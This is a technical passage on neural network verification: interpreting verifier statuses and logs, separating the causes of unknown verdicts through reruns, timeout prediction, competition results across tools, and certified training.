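A developer can instead add a bounding rule for the missing operator. The rule must give valid lower and upper linear bounds for every possible input range, and branch and bound may also need a rule for where to split. This avoids the extra neurons that a rewrite adds, but a mistake in the rule can make the tool report false properties as proved. *SoundnessBench* exposed an average-pooling bug that had this effect.

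### Showing that two networks are equivalent

A user can check a counterexample for a rewritten network by running the original network on the same input. DNNV does this automatically. A proof about the rewritten network applies to the original only if the two networks agree on the whole input region or differ by a known amount.

If the original and rewritten margins never differ by more than δ, and the rewritten margin is at least δ everywhere, then the original margin is at least zero and the property holds for the original too. If each of a classifier's scores changes by at most δ, the margin can change by up to 2δ, so the proof needs a rewritten margin of at least 2δ.

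Running both networks on many inputs can reveal a difference but cannot prove that δ is small enough. A verifier can prove it by bounding the difference between the two outputs, and version 2.0 of VNN-LIB can express that query directly. But the verifier has to process the original network, including the operator that caused the problem. If no tool can do that, the user needs a mathematical argument for the rewrite, like the formula for batch normalisation. Such an argument usually assumes exact arithmetic, so δ still has to allow for rounding.

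If a replacement was only trained to behave like the original, a proof about the replacement does not apply to the original unless someone also bounds the replacement's error. For example, a proof for the single large network in NN4Sys does not apply to the original tree of networks. Likewise, a stability proof in LSNC-ReLU covers the learned model of the quadrotor, and extending it to the original equations would require a bound on how far the two can differ.

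## How to find the cause from a verifier's output

An unsupported layer usually stops a run with an error, but most other causes can produce the same status word. To tell them apart, a user has to read the bounds, counts and timings in the verifier's log, and sometimes repeat the run with one setting changed.

### Status words

Tools use different words for the same verdict. For NeuralSAT, the table gives the competition's result categories.

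| Tool | Proof | Counterexample | Neither | Causes that the "neither" words merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (Python interface) | "verified" | "falsified" | "unknown" | Loose bounds with the search off, a search that is too large, a margin near zero |
| Marabou | "unsat" | "sat" | "timeout", "unknown", "error" | "timeout": loose bounds, a large search, slow bounding. "error": unsupported layers, faults in the tool |
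| PyRAT | "True" | "False" | "Timeout", or an unknown result | "Timeout": as for Marabou. Unknown: bounds too imprecise |
| NeuralSAT (competition) | Holds | Violated | Timeout, runtime error, unknown | Runtime error: memory failures, unsupported layers, crashes |
| MATLAB | "verified" | "violated" | "unproven" | Loose bounds, counterexamples that nobody has found |

The Python interface that Li and colleagues document has only three statuses, so it returns "unknown" both when a run reaches its time limit (360 seconds by default) and when a run never started a search.

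According to Marabou's documentation, the solver returns SAT if some values satisfy all the constraints. In a verification query, the constraints describe a counterexample, so "sat" means that one exists, though it is easy to misread as good news. CAISAR's source code, in the Frama-C repository, searches Marabou's output for "timeout" and "unknown". An older version of that code looks for "True", "False" and "Timeout" in PyRAT's output. In a March 2024 bug report on Marabou's issue page, a user described getting "error" instead of "sat" or "unsat".

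Marabou's Python function for solving a query returns a set of values and a statistics object. Marabou's reference pages say the set is empty if the answer is UNSAT, but they list no separate value for a timeout, so a script should check the statistics before it counts an empty set as a proof. Timeouts are routine in one of Marabou's modes, which gives each part of the problem 5 seconds, divides any part that takes longer into four, and multiplies the limit by 1.5. A run in that mode may still end in a proof even if its log is full of timeouts for individual parts.

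One property can also produce several statuses. Marabou accepts only conditions joined by "and", so CAISAR splits an "or" into separate files. In a counterexample for a ten-class classifier, any of the nine wrong classes can outscore the correct one, so CAISAR writes nine files. If Marabou returns "unsat" for eight files and "timeout" for the ninth, the whole property is undecided, but the user knows which class to look at.

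MATLAB can report a status for each class directly, using the second output described in MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*. In this output, "<undefined>" marks the correct class and doesn't indicate a failure. The output is not available for ONNX or PyTorch networks.

For networks in MATLAB's own format, the function computes bounds but runs no attack. It returns "violated" only if the bounds place the whole region in a wrong class, so most false properties come back as "unproven". In one MathWorks example with 500 images of digits and changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the function verified 38 images, found no violations and left 462 unproven. Those counts don't show how many of the 462 have counterexamples. In another example, which used a PyTorch network and ran an attack, 13 of 20 images came back as "violated" and only 3 as "unproven".

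Scripts that call a verifier can group even more causes under "unknown". CTRAIN's *abCROWN* documents a Python wrapper around α,β-CROWN. If the verifier raises an error, such as running out of graphics memory, the wrapper prints the details and returns "unknown". A second wrapper stops any process that exceeds its time limit by 20% and also returns "unknown".

The recorded running time can also be wrong. When α,β-CROWN itself returns "unknown", CTRAIN prints a timeout message and records ten times the running time as a penalty, or ten times the full time limit if the run ended early. With the default limit of 600 seconds, a run that stopped after 5 seconds is recorded as 6,000 seconds. A user can't tell an early stop from a timeout using only the results file and needs the original log.

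### Bounds and margins in the log

To predict which runs would time out, König used many of the numbers that verifiers compute during a run. A user can inspect the same numbers manually.

The root bound shows how far the search has to raise the lower bound. If the log gives the root bound before and after tightening, the difference shows how much slope optimisation gained. According to MathWorks, α,β-CROWN takes up to 100 optimisation steps by default and stops early after 10 steps without improvement. If it used all 100 and the bound was still rising, more steps might tighten it further.

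A root bound of −0.5 is hard to interpret without a scale. Multiplying a network's last layer by 10 multiplies every margin and bound by 10, but the query is as hard as before. The lowest margin an attack finds on the same query gives a scale, because it is an upper bound on the true minimum. A root bound of −0.01 is close to a proof if the true minimum is near 1, but not if the true minimum is 0.0001.

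An attack margin near zero suggests that the property is either false or barely true. A large margin is only weak evidence that the property is true. Comparing the attack margin with the margin at the original input, which König calls the prediction margin, helps show how much progress the attack made. If the two are identical, the attack made none, as can happen in networks with sign functions.

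The usefulness of the attack's margin also depends on the settings. α,β-CROWN's default attack uses 64 random starts of 100 steps each. The developers' file for ACAS Xu, which MathWorks reproduces in *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, uses 10,000 starts. When the tool splits inputs, a separate setting delays the attack on the smaller pieces. The default delay is 10⁸ seconds, about three years, so in practice this attack never runs unless the user lowers the number. The ACAS Xu file lowers it to 80 seconds.

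König notes that the number of unstable neurons limits the depth of a search that splits neurons. If a ReLU network has none, the root bound is already exact, apart from rounding. But a large count doesn't always mean a large search, and loose bounds in early layers can inflate the count.

### The size and speed of the search

König records both the subproblems the verifier has bounded and those it has created but not yet bounded. The number still open is the most useful count for diagnosis. If it keeps growing, the search is probably too large for the time limit. If it stays small while the splits get deeper, the verifier is probably stuck in a few places where the margin is close to zero.

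The proof is complete only when every subproblem is closed. A run that has closed 98% of them may still be far from finished, because a single open subproblem can take more work than all the closed ones together.

The worst remaining bound is the lowest bound among the open subproblems, and the property is proved once this bound reaches zero. The bound often rises in steps. In the earlier network with 100 copies of the two-neuron pair, a best-first search takes three times as long to achieve each rise of 1 as it took for the previous one. A flat stretch is therefore normal, and with depth-first search it can last for most of the run.

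The meaning of tree depth depends on the kind of split. With neuron splitting, depth is the number of neurons fixed so far, and a depth close to the number of unstable neurons means few are left to split. With input splitting, depth shows how small the pieces of the input region are. For example, 40 cuts shared equally between two inputs halve each side 20 times. The log usually gives the depth of the deepest branch, which may be far deeper than the rest.

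For networks with few inputs, it can help to plot the safe, unknown and unsafe parts of the input space. PyRAT's website shows that the tool can do this. A thin unknown strip next to an unsafe area suggests small margins there, while unknown pieces scattered throughout suggest loose bounds.

The time per batch shows whether the verifier had time for a substantial search. With a 20-second limit and 4 seconds per batch of 64 subproblems, it can bound at most 320. A timeout after five batches is stronger evidence that bounding the network is slow than that the tree is large. König also counts the time already spent on an unfinished batch, since a run stuck in its first batch has no completed batches to average.

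When a run fails for lack of memory, the size of the failed request, which the error message usually gives, is more informative than peak memory. Peak memory can make the run look closer to the limit than it was, or further from it. A high peak may only mean that memory was available, because α,β-CROWN can enlarge its batches automatically. System monitors also count memory that PyTorch, the software library it runs on, has finished with but not released. The peak can also be misleadingly low, because it doesn't include failed requests. For example, a program that is using 10 GB of a 24 GB card and requests 17 GB more will fail with a recorded peak of only 10 GB.

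### A procedure in six questions

The order matters because an early failure can make the later numbers missing or meaningless.

1. Did the network load, and did every layer receive a bound? An error that names an operator points to an unsupported layer. A warning about interval bounds, or a sudden widening of the bounds at one layer, suggests that the tool fell back on a cruder rule. Problems can also come from the file reader. A bug report from February 2024 on Marabou's issue page describes a discrepancy between its C++ and Python readers on a max-pooling network. MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN requires classifiers without a final softmax. Removing it is safe because softmax doesn't change which class has the highest score.

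2. Did memory fail before or during the search? If the error comes before the root bound, the coefficient matrices or slopes are probably too large. If it comes after some batches, the cause is either the batch size or the list of open subproblems. A sudden failure on the first full batch suggests the batch, while a slow climb suggests the list. A missing root bound is not always a sign of failure, since the ACAS Xu file switches that stage off.

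3. Did the search run at all? In MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN, setting `GeneralCompleteVerifier` to "skip" turns it off. In the Python interface, setting `bab/max_iterations` to 1 has the same effect, according to Li and colleagues. The command lines for PyRAT in the Frama-C repository switch splitting on with `--split`. For networks in MATLAB's own format, the function offers only CROWN and α-CROWN, so "unproven" there never means that a search timed out.

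4. Did the search run out of splits? The log then shows time remaining and an undecided subproblem with no unstable neurons. In a ReLU network, likely causes are splits that contradict each other, or rounding. Networks with tanh or products don't run out of splits in this way.

5. Was the worst bound still rising at the time limit? If it was, and the number of open subproblems was growing, the search was too large for the limit. If only a few were open and the bound was creeping towards zero, the margin is probably zero or very small.

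6. Is the attack's margin close to zero? If so, a stronger attack is worth trying before a longer search. If not, loose bounds become more likely, although a hidden counterexample is still possible.

### Reruns that separate causes

If the log is consistent with several causes, a user can change one setting and run the query again. The other settings, including the random seed, should stay fixed. α,β-CROWN has a deterministic mode, which is slower but makes runs easier to reproduce.

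| Change | Result and likely cause | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller input region | A proof points to loose bounds or too large a search on the full region. The same loading error points to an unsupported layer. | A counterexample in the part left out |
| Branch and bound switched on | A proof shows that the root bound was too loose. | If there is no proof: a large search, a zero margin or a false property |
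| 64-bit arithmetic | A new proof, or a counterexample that disappears, points to rounding. | The violation may be real when the network runs in 32-bit |
| Smaller batch | If the memory error disappears, the batch was too large. | A timeout, because each round now covers less |
| Longer limit | A proof shows that the search was finite and the first limit too short. | If there is no proof: a very large search or one that never ends |
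| Stronger attack | A counterexample shows that the property is false and the first attack was too weak. | If it finds nothing: a better-hidden counterexample |
| Slightly weaker property | A proof, where the original stalls just below zero, points to a tiny margin. | The original may be false by less than the change |

Trying several region sizes gives more information than trying one smaller region. In a MathWorks example, the verification function checks one digit image with changes from 0 to 0.1 per pixel in steps of 0.005, and the largest change it verifies is 0.06. An attack can then search for the smallest change that alters the network's prediction. If that is 0.065, better bounds could verify only slightly larger changes. If it is 0.3, either the bounds are loose or the attack is weak.

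Switching to 64-bit arithmetic doubles the memory each number takes, and many graphics cards are much slower in this mode, so a new timeout or memory error after the switch is not evidence about rounding. In α,β-CROWN, the right setting to change in a batch-size test depends on when memory runs out. `SolverBatchSize` controls how many subproblems the tool bounds at once, and `SolverCrownBatchSize` controls how many rows of a coefficient matrix it computes at once. If memory runs out before the search starts, only `SolverCrownBatchSize` can help of the two.

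Some properties have a margin of zero by design, and it is standard practice to weaken them slightly. Li and colleagues check the stability of a controller by requiring a function to fall at every step. At the resting point the function can't fall, so the change there is zero. They allow a rise of up to 10⁻⁶ so that this point doesn't block the proof.

For PyRAT, another useful rerun changes the kind of bounds. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that combining several abstract domains (ways of describing a set of values) can improve an imprecise result. The Frama-C repository has one configuration that uses a single domain and another that uses two. If only the second proves the same query, loose bounds are the likely cause of the first configuration's unknown verdict.

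MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks* shows how reruns can distinguish between two causes of an "unproven" result. Two aircraft are 15,000 feet apart on a collision course, and the network's output is a weak right turn. The example tests whether that output stays the same when both aircraft's speeds are uncertain.

With an uncertainty of 3%, CROWN proves the property. With 8%, it returns "unproven", and the results by class show that it hasn't ruled out two of the four alternatives, a strong right turn and no turn. Splitting the range of the other aircraft's speed in two gives a proof for each half. The halves cover the whole region, so the property is true and the original bounds were too loose. α-CROWN also proves the property on the unsplit region.

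With 25%, α-CROWN returns "unproven" for all four alternatives. The example then runs an attack from random starting points, and the eighth attempt finds a case where the network gives no turn advice and the other aircraft is flying much more slowly than in the original scenario. The property is therefore false at 25%, so no tighter bound could have proved it.

### Three invented logs

The three logs below are invented, and real tools use other layouts. All three end with the same status. In the tables, "bounded" is the number of subproblems bounded so far, including the original query.

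The first is for an image classifier with 1,000 ReLU neurons:

```
INVENTED LOG 1
all 7 layers bounded
attack: best margin 0.84
root bound: -2.31, after tightening: -1.12
unstable neurons: 412
time     bounded    open    worst bound  depth
  3 s      1,001     430       -0.92       12
 30 s     10,001   4,100       -0.72       17
300 s    100,001  39,000       -0.52       21
status: unknown
```

The network loaded, the verifier did not run out of memory, and the search ran until it reached the 300-second limit. Only 21 of the 412 unstable neurons are fixed on the deepest branch, so there are still neurons left to split. The worst bound is still rising, but the number of open subproblems grows almost tenfold from one row of the output to the next. The search is too large to finish within the limit because the root bound is loose.

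Each rise of 0.20 in the worst bound has taken ten times as many subproblems as the one before. At that rate, the remaining 0.52 will take 2.6 more factors of ten, or about 400 times the work so far, which is about 33 hours. A linear estimate from the last two rows, where the bound rose by 0.20 in 270 seconds, would give only about 12 minutes. The 33-hour figure is still rough, and if the property is false, the worst bound will never reach zero.

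```
INVENTED LOG 2
all 9 layers supported
attack: best margin 0.84
bounding layer 6: 65,536 neurons
memory error: requested 17.2 GB, 9.8 GB free
peak memory: 14.2 GB of 24 GB
time: 14 s of 300 s
status: unknown
```

The attack has the same best margin as before, but the run stopped before it had a root bound. The peak of 14.2 GB leaves out the failed request, so it understates how much memory the run needed. A longer time limit would not help, and neither would a smaller batch of subproblems, because there are none yet. Computing 8,192 rows of the matrix at a time would reduce the request to about 2.1 GB. If the rerun then prints a root bound, memory was the first obstacle, but there may be others, since this log does not show how loose the bounds are.

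The third log uses the two-neuron network, f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with the property f ≤ 2. The tool cuts each open square into four and has a limit of 20 rounds:

```
INVENTED LOG 3
all layers bounded
attack: best margin 0.000000
root bound: -1.000000, after tightening: -1.000000
unstable neurons: 2
round   bounded   open   worst bound
  1         5       2     -0.500000
  5        37       2     -0.031250
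 10        77       2     -0.000977
 20       157       2     -0.000001
time: 0.2 s of 300 s
status: unknown
```

More rounds would not help here, although this looks like the most promising of the three, with the worst bound one millionth below zero and 116 of the 118 pieces closed. Each round only halves the distance to zero, two squares are always open, and the attack's margin is exactly zero. This is the endless search at the corners described earlier.

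Two reruns confirm this. The verifier proves the slightly weaker property f ≤ 2.001 after ten rounds, which shows that the bounds become tight enough when the property has a small margin. It then proves f ≤ 2 itself by splitting neurons instead of inputs. In the first log, weakening the property by 0.001 would make almost no difference, because the worst bound is still −0.52.

### When causes combine

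An unknown verdict often has more than one cause, but the status shows only the last step before the verifier stopped. In the first log, that step was a timeout, which either a better root bound or a faster machine could have prevented.

Tightening the relaxation can shorten a search far more than speeding up the verifier. In the network with 100 copies, the search for f ≤ 280 starts from a root bound of −20 and takes about three days. A tighter relaxation that halved the shortfall to 10 would cut this to 5 seconds, while doubling the speed would still leave a day and a half. Calling this a timeout is correct, but it directs attention to speed rather than to the relaxation.

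One cause can also hide another. Extending the first run to 33 hours might turn the timeout into a memory error. Storing two 32-bit bounds for each of 1,000 neurons takes 8 KB per open subproblem. If 39% of subproblems stay open, the list of open ones reaches about 31 GB after 10 million subproblems, or about eight hours at the same speed. A machine with 32 GB of main memory would probably run out of memory around then. In König's tests of nnenum, memory errors hid timeouts instead.

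Causes can also form longer chains. For example, a crude rule for one layer can loosen the root bound, so the search grows and times out. It is best to fix the earliest problem in the log first and then rerun the whole procedure, because every later number may change.

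## What longer runs, other tools and retraining resolve

If the log shows that the search was still making progress, the simplest remedy is a longer time limit. The user can also try another verifier or retrain the network to get tighter bounds. On several benchmarks, a longer limit settles only a few more queries, while another tool may settle dozens. Retraining can remove most unknown verdicts, but the results apply only to the retrained network.

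### What a longer limit adds

Researchers usually show the effect of time with a cactus plot, which plots the number of queries a tool has settled against running time. Ladner and colleagues publish one for every benchmark in the 2026 competition. If a tool's curve is already flat at the time limit, a slightly longer run is unlikely to help.

Total running times can show the same effect. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) gave α,β-CROWN 600 seconds per query on 11 benchmarks. One benchmark, which has the same name as the verifier Marabou, contains 500 queries about a CIFAR-10 network. α,β-CROWN settled 193 of them, and the whole set took 51.73 hours. If the other 307 runs each lasted the full 600 seconds, they took 51.17 hours in total, which leaves about 34 minutes for the 193 settled queries, or about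 11 seconds each on average.

The settled queries took 34 minutes (2,028 seconds) in total, so at most six of them can have run for more than 300 seconds. Raising the limit from 300 to 600 seconds added no more than those six verdicts, while the 307 unsettled runs took another 25.6 hours, which is more than four hours of graphics card time for each extra verdict.

The calculation gives different results for other benchmarks:

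| Benchmark | Queries | Settled | Average time if settled | Most that can have taken over 300 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 500 | 251 | 5 s | 4 |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 | 11 s | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 361 | 16 s | 18 |
| Oval21 | 500 | 210 | 37 s | 25 |
| MNIST, 8_100 | 947 | 767 | 53 s | 135 |
| MNIST, 5_100 | 960 | 868 | 67 s | 193 |

The last column gives upper bounds, and the true numbers may be much lower. Still, a longer time limit could matter far more for the two fully connected MNIST networks at the bottom than for the vision transformer.

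All of this assumes that unsettled runs lasted the full 600 seconds. On another benchmark, Conv Big, some must have stopped early for a reason other than the time limit, so a longer limit would not have changed them. At 600 seconds each, its 11 unsettled runs would have taken 1.83 hours, but the whole set, including 918 settled queries, took 1.50 hours.

Longer runs bring diminishing returns mainly because the number of subproblems can grow exponentially with the number of splits. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) adds that splits tend to raise the bound less as the search tree gets deeper. Its verifier, BaDNB, keeps a running average of how much the bound rises from each subproblem to its children, and uses that average to decide when to run more iterations on each bound.

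Longer time limits help with some queries. In a preliminary test on the 60 queries of one 2026 competition benchmark, α,β-CROWN had settled 12 queries after 10 seconds, 24 after 100 seconds and 42 by the 1,000-second limit. It timed out on the other 18. The benchmark's designers selected the queries by running time to get this mix, so the proportions don't show how common slow queries are. In the competition itself, where the limit averaged 360 seconds, α,β-CROWN settled 38 queries, including at least 14 that had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out in the preliminary test.

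### Predicting a timeout

On the Marabou benchmark, 99% of the running time went to queries that never got a verdict. Kaulen, König and Hoos therefore built a program to recognise such queries early. König's doctoral thesis reports the same study, with some figures slightly changed.

The predictor uses the numbers that the previous section read from the log, such as the bounds, the tree depth and the time per batch. It works in three stages:

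1. The verifier runs on a set of training queries for up to 600 seconds each. Every 10 seconds, the program records these numbers. It also records whether the verifier settled the query in the end.
2. For each 10-second checkpoint, the program trains a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree applies a series of tests to the recorded numbers and predicts either a verdict or a timeout. König used 200 trees per forest. The training data also include the final numbers from runs that had already finished, so the forest can learn what a finished run looks like.
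3. On a new query, the verifier pauses every 10 seconds and the program consults the forest for that checkpoint. If the forest is confident enough of a timeout, the program stops the run and records "unknown". Otherwise the verifier continues to the next checkpoint.

The user sets the required confidence, θ. At θ = 0.5, the program stops a run as soon as more than half the trees predict a timeout. König used 0.99, which requires at least 199 of the 200 trees to agree if each casts one whole vote. A high threshold makes sense when verdicts matter more than time, because stopping a solvable run loses a verdict, while a hopeless run wastes only 10 more seconds before the next check.

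König tested the method on α,β-CROWN, VeriNet and Oval, a verifier that works much like α,β-CROWN. Not every tool could run every benchmark, so the tests covered 27 combinations of tool and benchmark. On average, the predictor identified 85% of timeouts and wrongly stopped 5% of solvable queries. It saved 64% of the running time. The earlier conference paper puts the share of timeouts identified at 84% and gives the same values for the other two measures.

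The 5% refers only to queries still running after 10 seconds. Verifiers had settled many others before then, so the overall loss was smaller. Across its 11 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN settled 5,767 queries with the predictor and 5,785 without it. Its total running time fell 78%, from 326 hours to 72. This is more than the 64% average because the predictor generally cut running time by the largest percentage on the benchmarks that took longest.

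Results on individual benchmarks varied widely:

| Benchmark and tool | Timeouts identified | Solvable queries stopped | Settled without and with predictor | Share of running time still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, α,β-CROWN | 99% | 10% | 193, 192 | 5% |
| Marabou, VeriNet | 95% | 53% | 176, 168 | 12% |
| Conv Big, α,β-CROWN | 43% | 0% | 918, 918 | 68% |
| Conv Small, α,β-CROWN | 100% | 20% | 979, 969 | 80% |
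| Conv Small, Oval | 9% | 0% | 958, 958 | 100% |

König attributes the weak results to a lack of examples. α,β-CROWN left only one of the 980 Conv Small queries unsettled, so the forests had almost no timeouts to learn from and stopped ten solvable queries as a result. The Marabou benchmark instead has few queries that finish after the first 10 seconds. VeriNet's 53% amounts to eight lost verdicts, which implies that only about 15 queries finished after that point.

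The savings would be smaller in practice. König applied the predictor to recordings of completed runs, training it on four fifths of each benchmark and testing it on the rest. The reported times leave out the training runs, which need the full time limit. A user with only the 500 Marabou queries would have to spend about 41 hours running 400 of them in full before saving almost 10 hours on the last 100. The predictor is worth training when many similar queries remain. König also picked the networks that had caused the most timeouts in past competitions, and there is less time to save on easier benchmarks.

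In the study, an "unsolvable" query is one that a particular tool could not settle on one machine within 600 seconds. On the 5_100 network, Oval left 530 of 960 queries unsettled, and the predictor identified 96% of the timeouts without stopping any solvable run. Those predictions were correct for Oval, but α,β-CROWN settled at least 438 of the 530 queries under the same limit.

### The same queries with different tools

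The 2026 competition shows how often this happens. The four highest-ranked tools in the main track all used the same type of machine, with the same limit for each query apart from small adjustments for start-up time. Their results were sometimes far apart:

| Benchmark | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – |
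| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | – |
| ml4acopf | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| Vision transformer | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |

A dash means that Ladner and colleagues list no result, as they do for a tool that timed out on every query.

α,β-CROWN proved every property in NN4Sys, so the 73 that NeuralSAT left without a verdict were provable on the same hardware. LSNC-ReLU is an even clearer case, because its network has only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 80 queries, proving 68 of them, while PyRAT found eight counterexamples but proved none of the properties.

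Tools can also differ widely on a single query. For one of the ACAS Xu properties, nine tools reported a proof, and PyRAT took less than two seconds. NNV and three others had no correct verdict within the 116-second limit.

The tools differ mostly in how many properties they prove. SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits, found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, 27% as many. On the malware benchmark it settled 149 of 150 queries, so branch and bound is hardly necessary there. On CIFAR-100 it found as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but proved none of the 127 properties that α,β-CROWN proved.

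Even the winner left 209 of the 3,373 queries without a correct verdict. Five benchmarks of image classifiers account for 190 of them:

- Vision transformer: 77
- CIFAR-100: 40
- CORA: 28
- TinyImageNet: 23
- The benchmark selected by running time: 22

The first figure may overstate how many of the vision-transformer queries are beyond current tools. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples. False proofs on the vision-transformer benchmark would probably go unpenalised, because other tools are unlikely to find counterexamples. In the report on the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues explain that the benchmark's designers removed queries for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so the benchmark may fail to expose unsound verifiers. α,β-CROWN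 confirms 123 of ACT's proofs, but the other 77 need a second check before anyone relies on them.

Extra time alone would probably not help α,β-CROWN much with these transformers. In the 600-second runs on a similar set of 500 queries, at most 13 of the verdicts came after 100 seconds, the competition's limit. The designers had removed the queries that plain bound propagation could prove easily, so α,β-CROWN's 61.5% does not apply to vision transformers in general.

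NNV received credit for 93 proofs on CIFAR-100, compared with PyRAT's 88, but an unknown number of NNV's proofs may come from its probabilistic method.

The gaps also partly reflect how much work each team put into tuning its tool. Teams may tune their tools for each benchmark, though NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without tuning. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future competitions. On a network outside the competition, a tool with default settings may do considerably worse than these tables suggest, and changing the settings may help as much as switching tools.

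New verifiers have also become quicker to build. Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It came second in 2026, with 3,108 correct verdicts and no wrong ones in the main track.

### When the property needs its own algorithm

General-purpose verifiers can struggle when a property's input region has an unusual shape. Suppose an attacker may change any five pixels of an image by any amount. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, so checking each set separately is impractical. A linear bound can cover them all at once. For each pixel, the verifier computes the maximum amount by which changing that pixel could lower the linear function. It then subtracts the five largest amounts from the function's value on the original image. But this bound is often too loose when five or more pixels can change.

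*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into subproblems, starting with one for each pair of pixels. Each allows that pair and at most three other pixels, anywhere in the image, to change. Any set of five changed pixels contains some pair, so proving the property for all 306,936 pairs proves it for every set of five. The bound is also tighter for most pairs, because the verifier now subtracts the amounts for the two named pixels and the three largest amounts among the rest, and most pairs include at least one pixel with little influence. If the verifier still can't prove the property for a pair, the method names a third pixel and tries again.

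FocusBranch can also start with larger groups of pixels, each covering many pairs. Before the main search, it samples subproblems of different kinds to estimate how often each kind can be proved and how long that takes, then picks the plan with the shortest predicted time.

When five pixels were changed, a newer tool verified 87.2% of the candidate queries on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional networks. The strongest earlier tool verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. The earlier tool required each subproblem to contain all the changed pixels in one set, which works well only if large sets can be proved. More than half of its unknown verdicts on the fully connected networks therefore came from how it divided the problem.

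### Training for verifiability

If no tool can settle enough queries, the remaining option is to change the network. Certified training does this by making provable bounds part of the training objective. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of error, on each training image. Certified training typically instead lowers an upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed change to the image could cause (Melis, Martinez Del Rincon and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*).

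Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a fast way to compute that upper bound. If each input xⱼ can move by up to rⱼ in either direction, a neuron with weights wⱼ can move by up to the sum of |wⱼ|rⱼ. The training program passes these ranges through the network, then calculates the loss as if the correct class had its lowest possible score and every other class had its highest. Gradient descent lowers this loss by shrinking weights that widen the ranges and pushing unstable neurons to one side of zero.

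Suppose a ReLU neuron's input lies between −0.1 and 0.3 and its weight in the margin is −2. Interval bounds allow it to lower the margin by up to 0.6. The triangle relaxation is tighter, but its upper bound on the neuron's output is still 0.075 too high when the input is zero, and the weight doubles this to a margin error of up to 0.15. If training lowers the neuron's bias by 0.3, its input lies between −0.4 and 0 and its output is always 0. The neuron then no longer lowers the margin, both relaxations are exact, and branch and bound has one fewer neuron to split.

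But the neuron no longer responds to changes within that region. If this happens to many neurons on many images, the network loses information it needs to tell classes apart. *CTBench* (Mao et al., 2025) found that certified networks do have fewer active neurons.

Training a network with a relaxation can greatly reduce unknown verdicts. In the MNIST tests by Salman and colleagues, the fast bound and attack left 55.5% of images undecided on the adversarially trained network but only 4.9% on the one trained with a relaxation. Using the exact solver on the adversarially trained network reduced the undecided share by less, even with an hour per image.

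Most queries on more recent, larger networks are still easy to settle. The benchmark selected by running time came from six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which minimises a weighted combination of the loss under attack and the interval bound. In the full preliminary test on these networks, α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of queries. The other 95% include queries where it found a counterexample, so the share of images with a proof is below 95%.

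### The cost in accuracy

A network that gives every image the same class is perfectly robust, and a verifier can prove this at once, but on ten equally common classes the network is wrong 90% of the time. Certified training has to avoid this extreme, and the weight on the interval bound determines how close the trained network comes to it.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe the resulting trade-off between natural accuracy (the share of unchanged images the network classifies correctly) and certified accuracy (the share for which a verifier can also prove robustness). They object to the common practice of reporting a single setting for each training method. Suppose one method is reported with 80% natural and 60% certified accuracy, and another with 70% and 65%. Neither is better on both measures, but a different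 weight might have moved the first method to 70% and 68%, matching the second on natural accuracy and beating it on certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues add that cleverly reducing this kind of regularisation is crucial, especially for large input regions.

The two networks in the competition's vision-transformer benchmark show how hard it is to isolate the effect of an interval loss on accuracy. Their designers trained one on attacked images alone and added an interval loss with a weight of 0.01 when training the other. The second is slightly more accurate on unchanged images, at 62.2% against 59.8%. But it also has an extra layer and smaller image patches, and it was trained against pixel changes only half as large, so the comparison doesn't rule out that the interval loss reduced accuracy.

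Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network, because an unknown verdict counts against it just as a counterexample does. A better tool or a longer time limit can raise the figure without changing any weights. Researchers comparing two training methods therefore need to use the same verifier and time limit for both.

A proof for a retrained network applies only to that network. Retraining changes the weights and the outputs on ordinary inputs, so the user has to measure accuracy again and repeat any other tests. Retraining may also help less if the user later asks about larger input changes than the training allowed for. The original network's verdict is still "unknown", and if that network has an undiscovered counterexample, anyone who keeps using it is still exposed to that failure.
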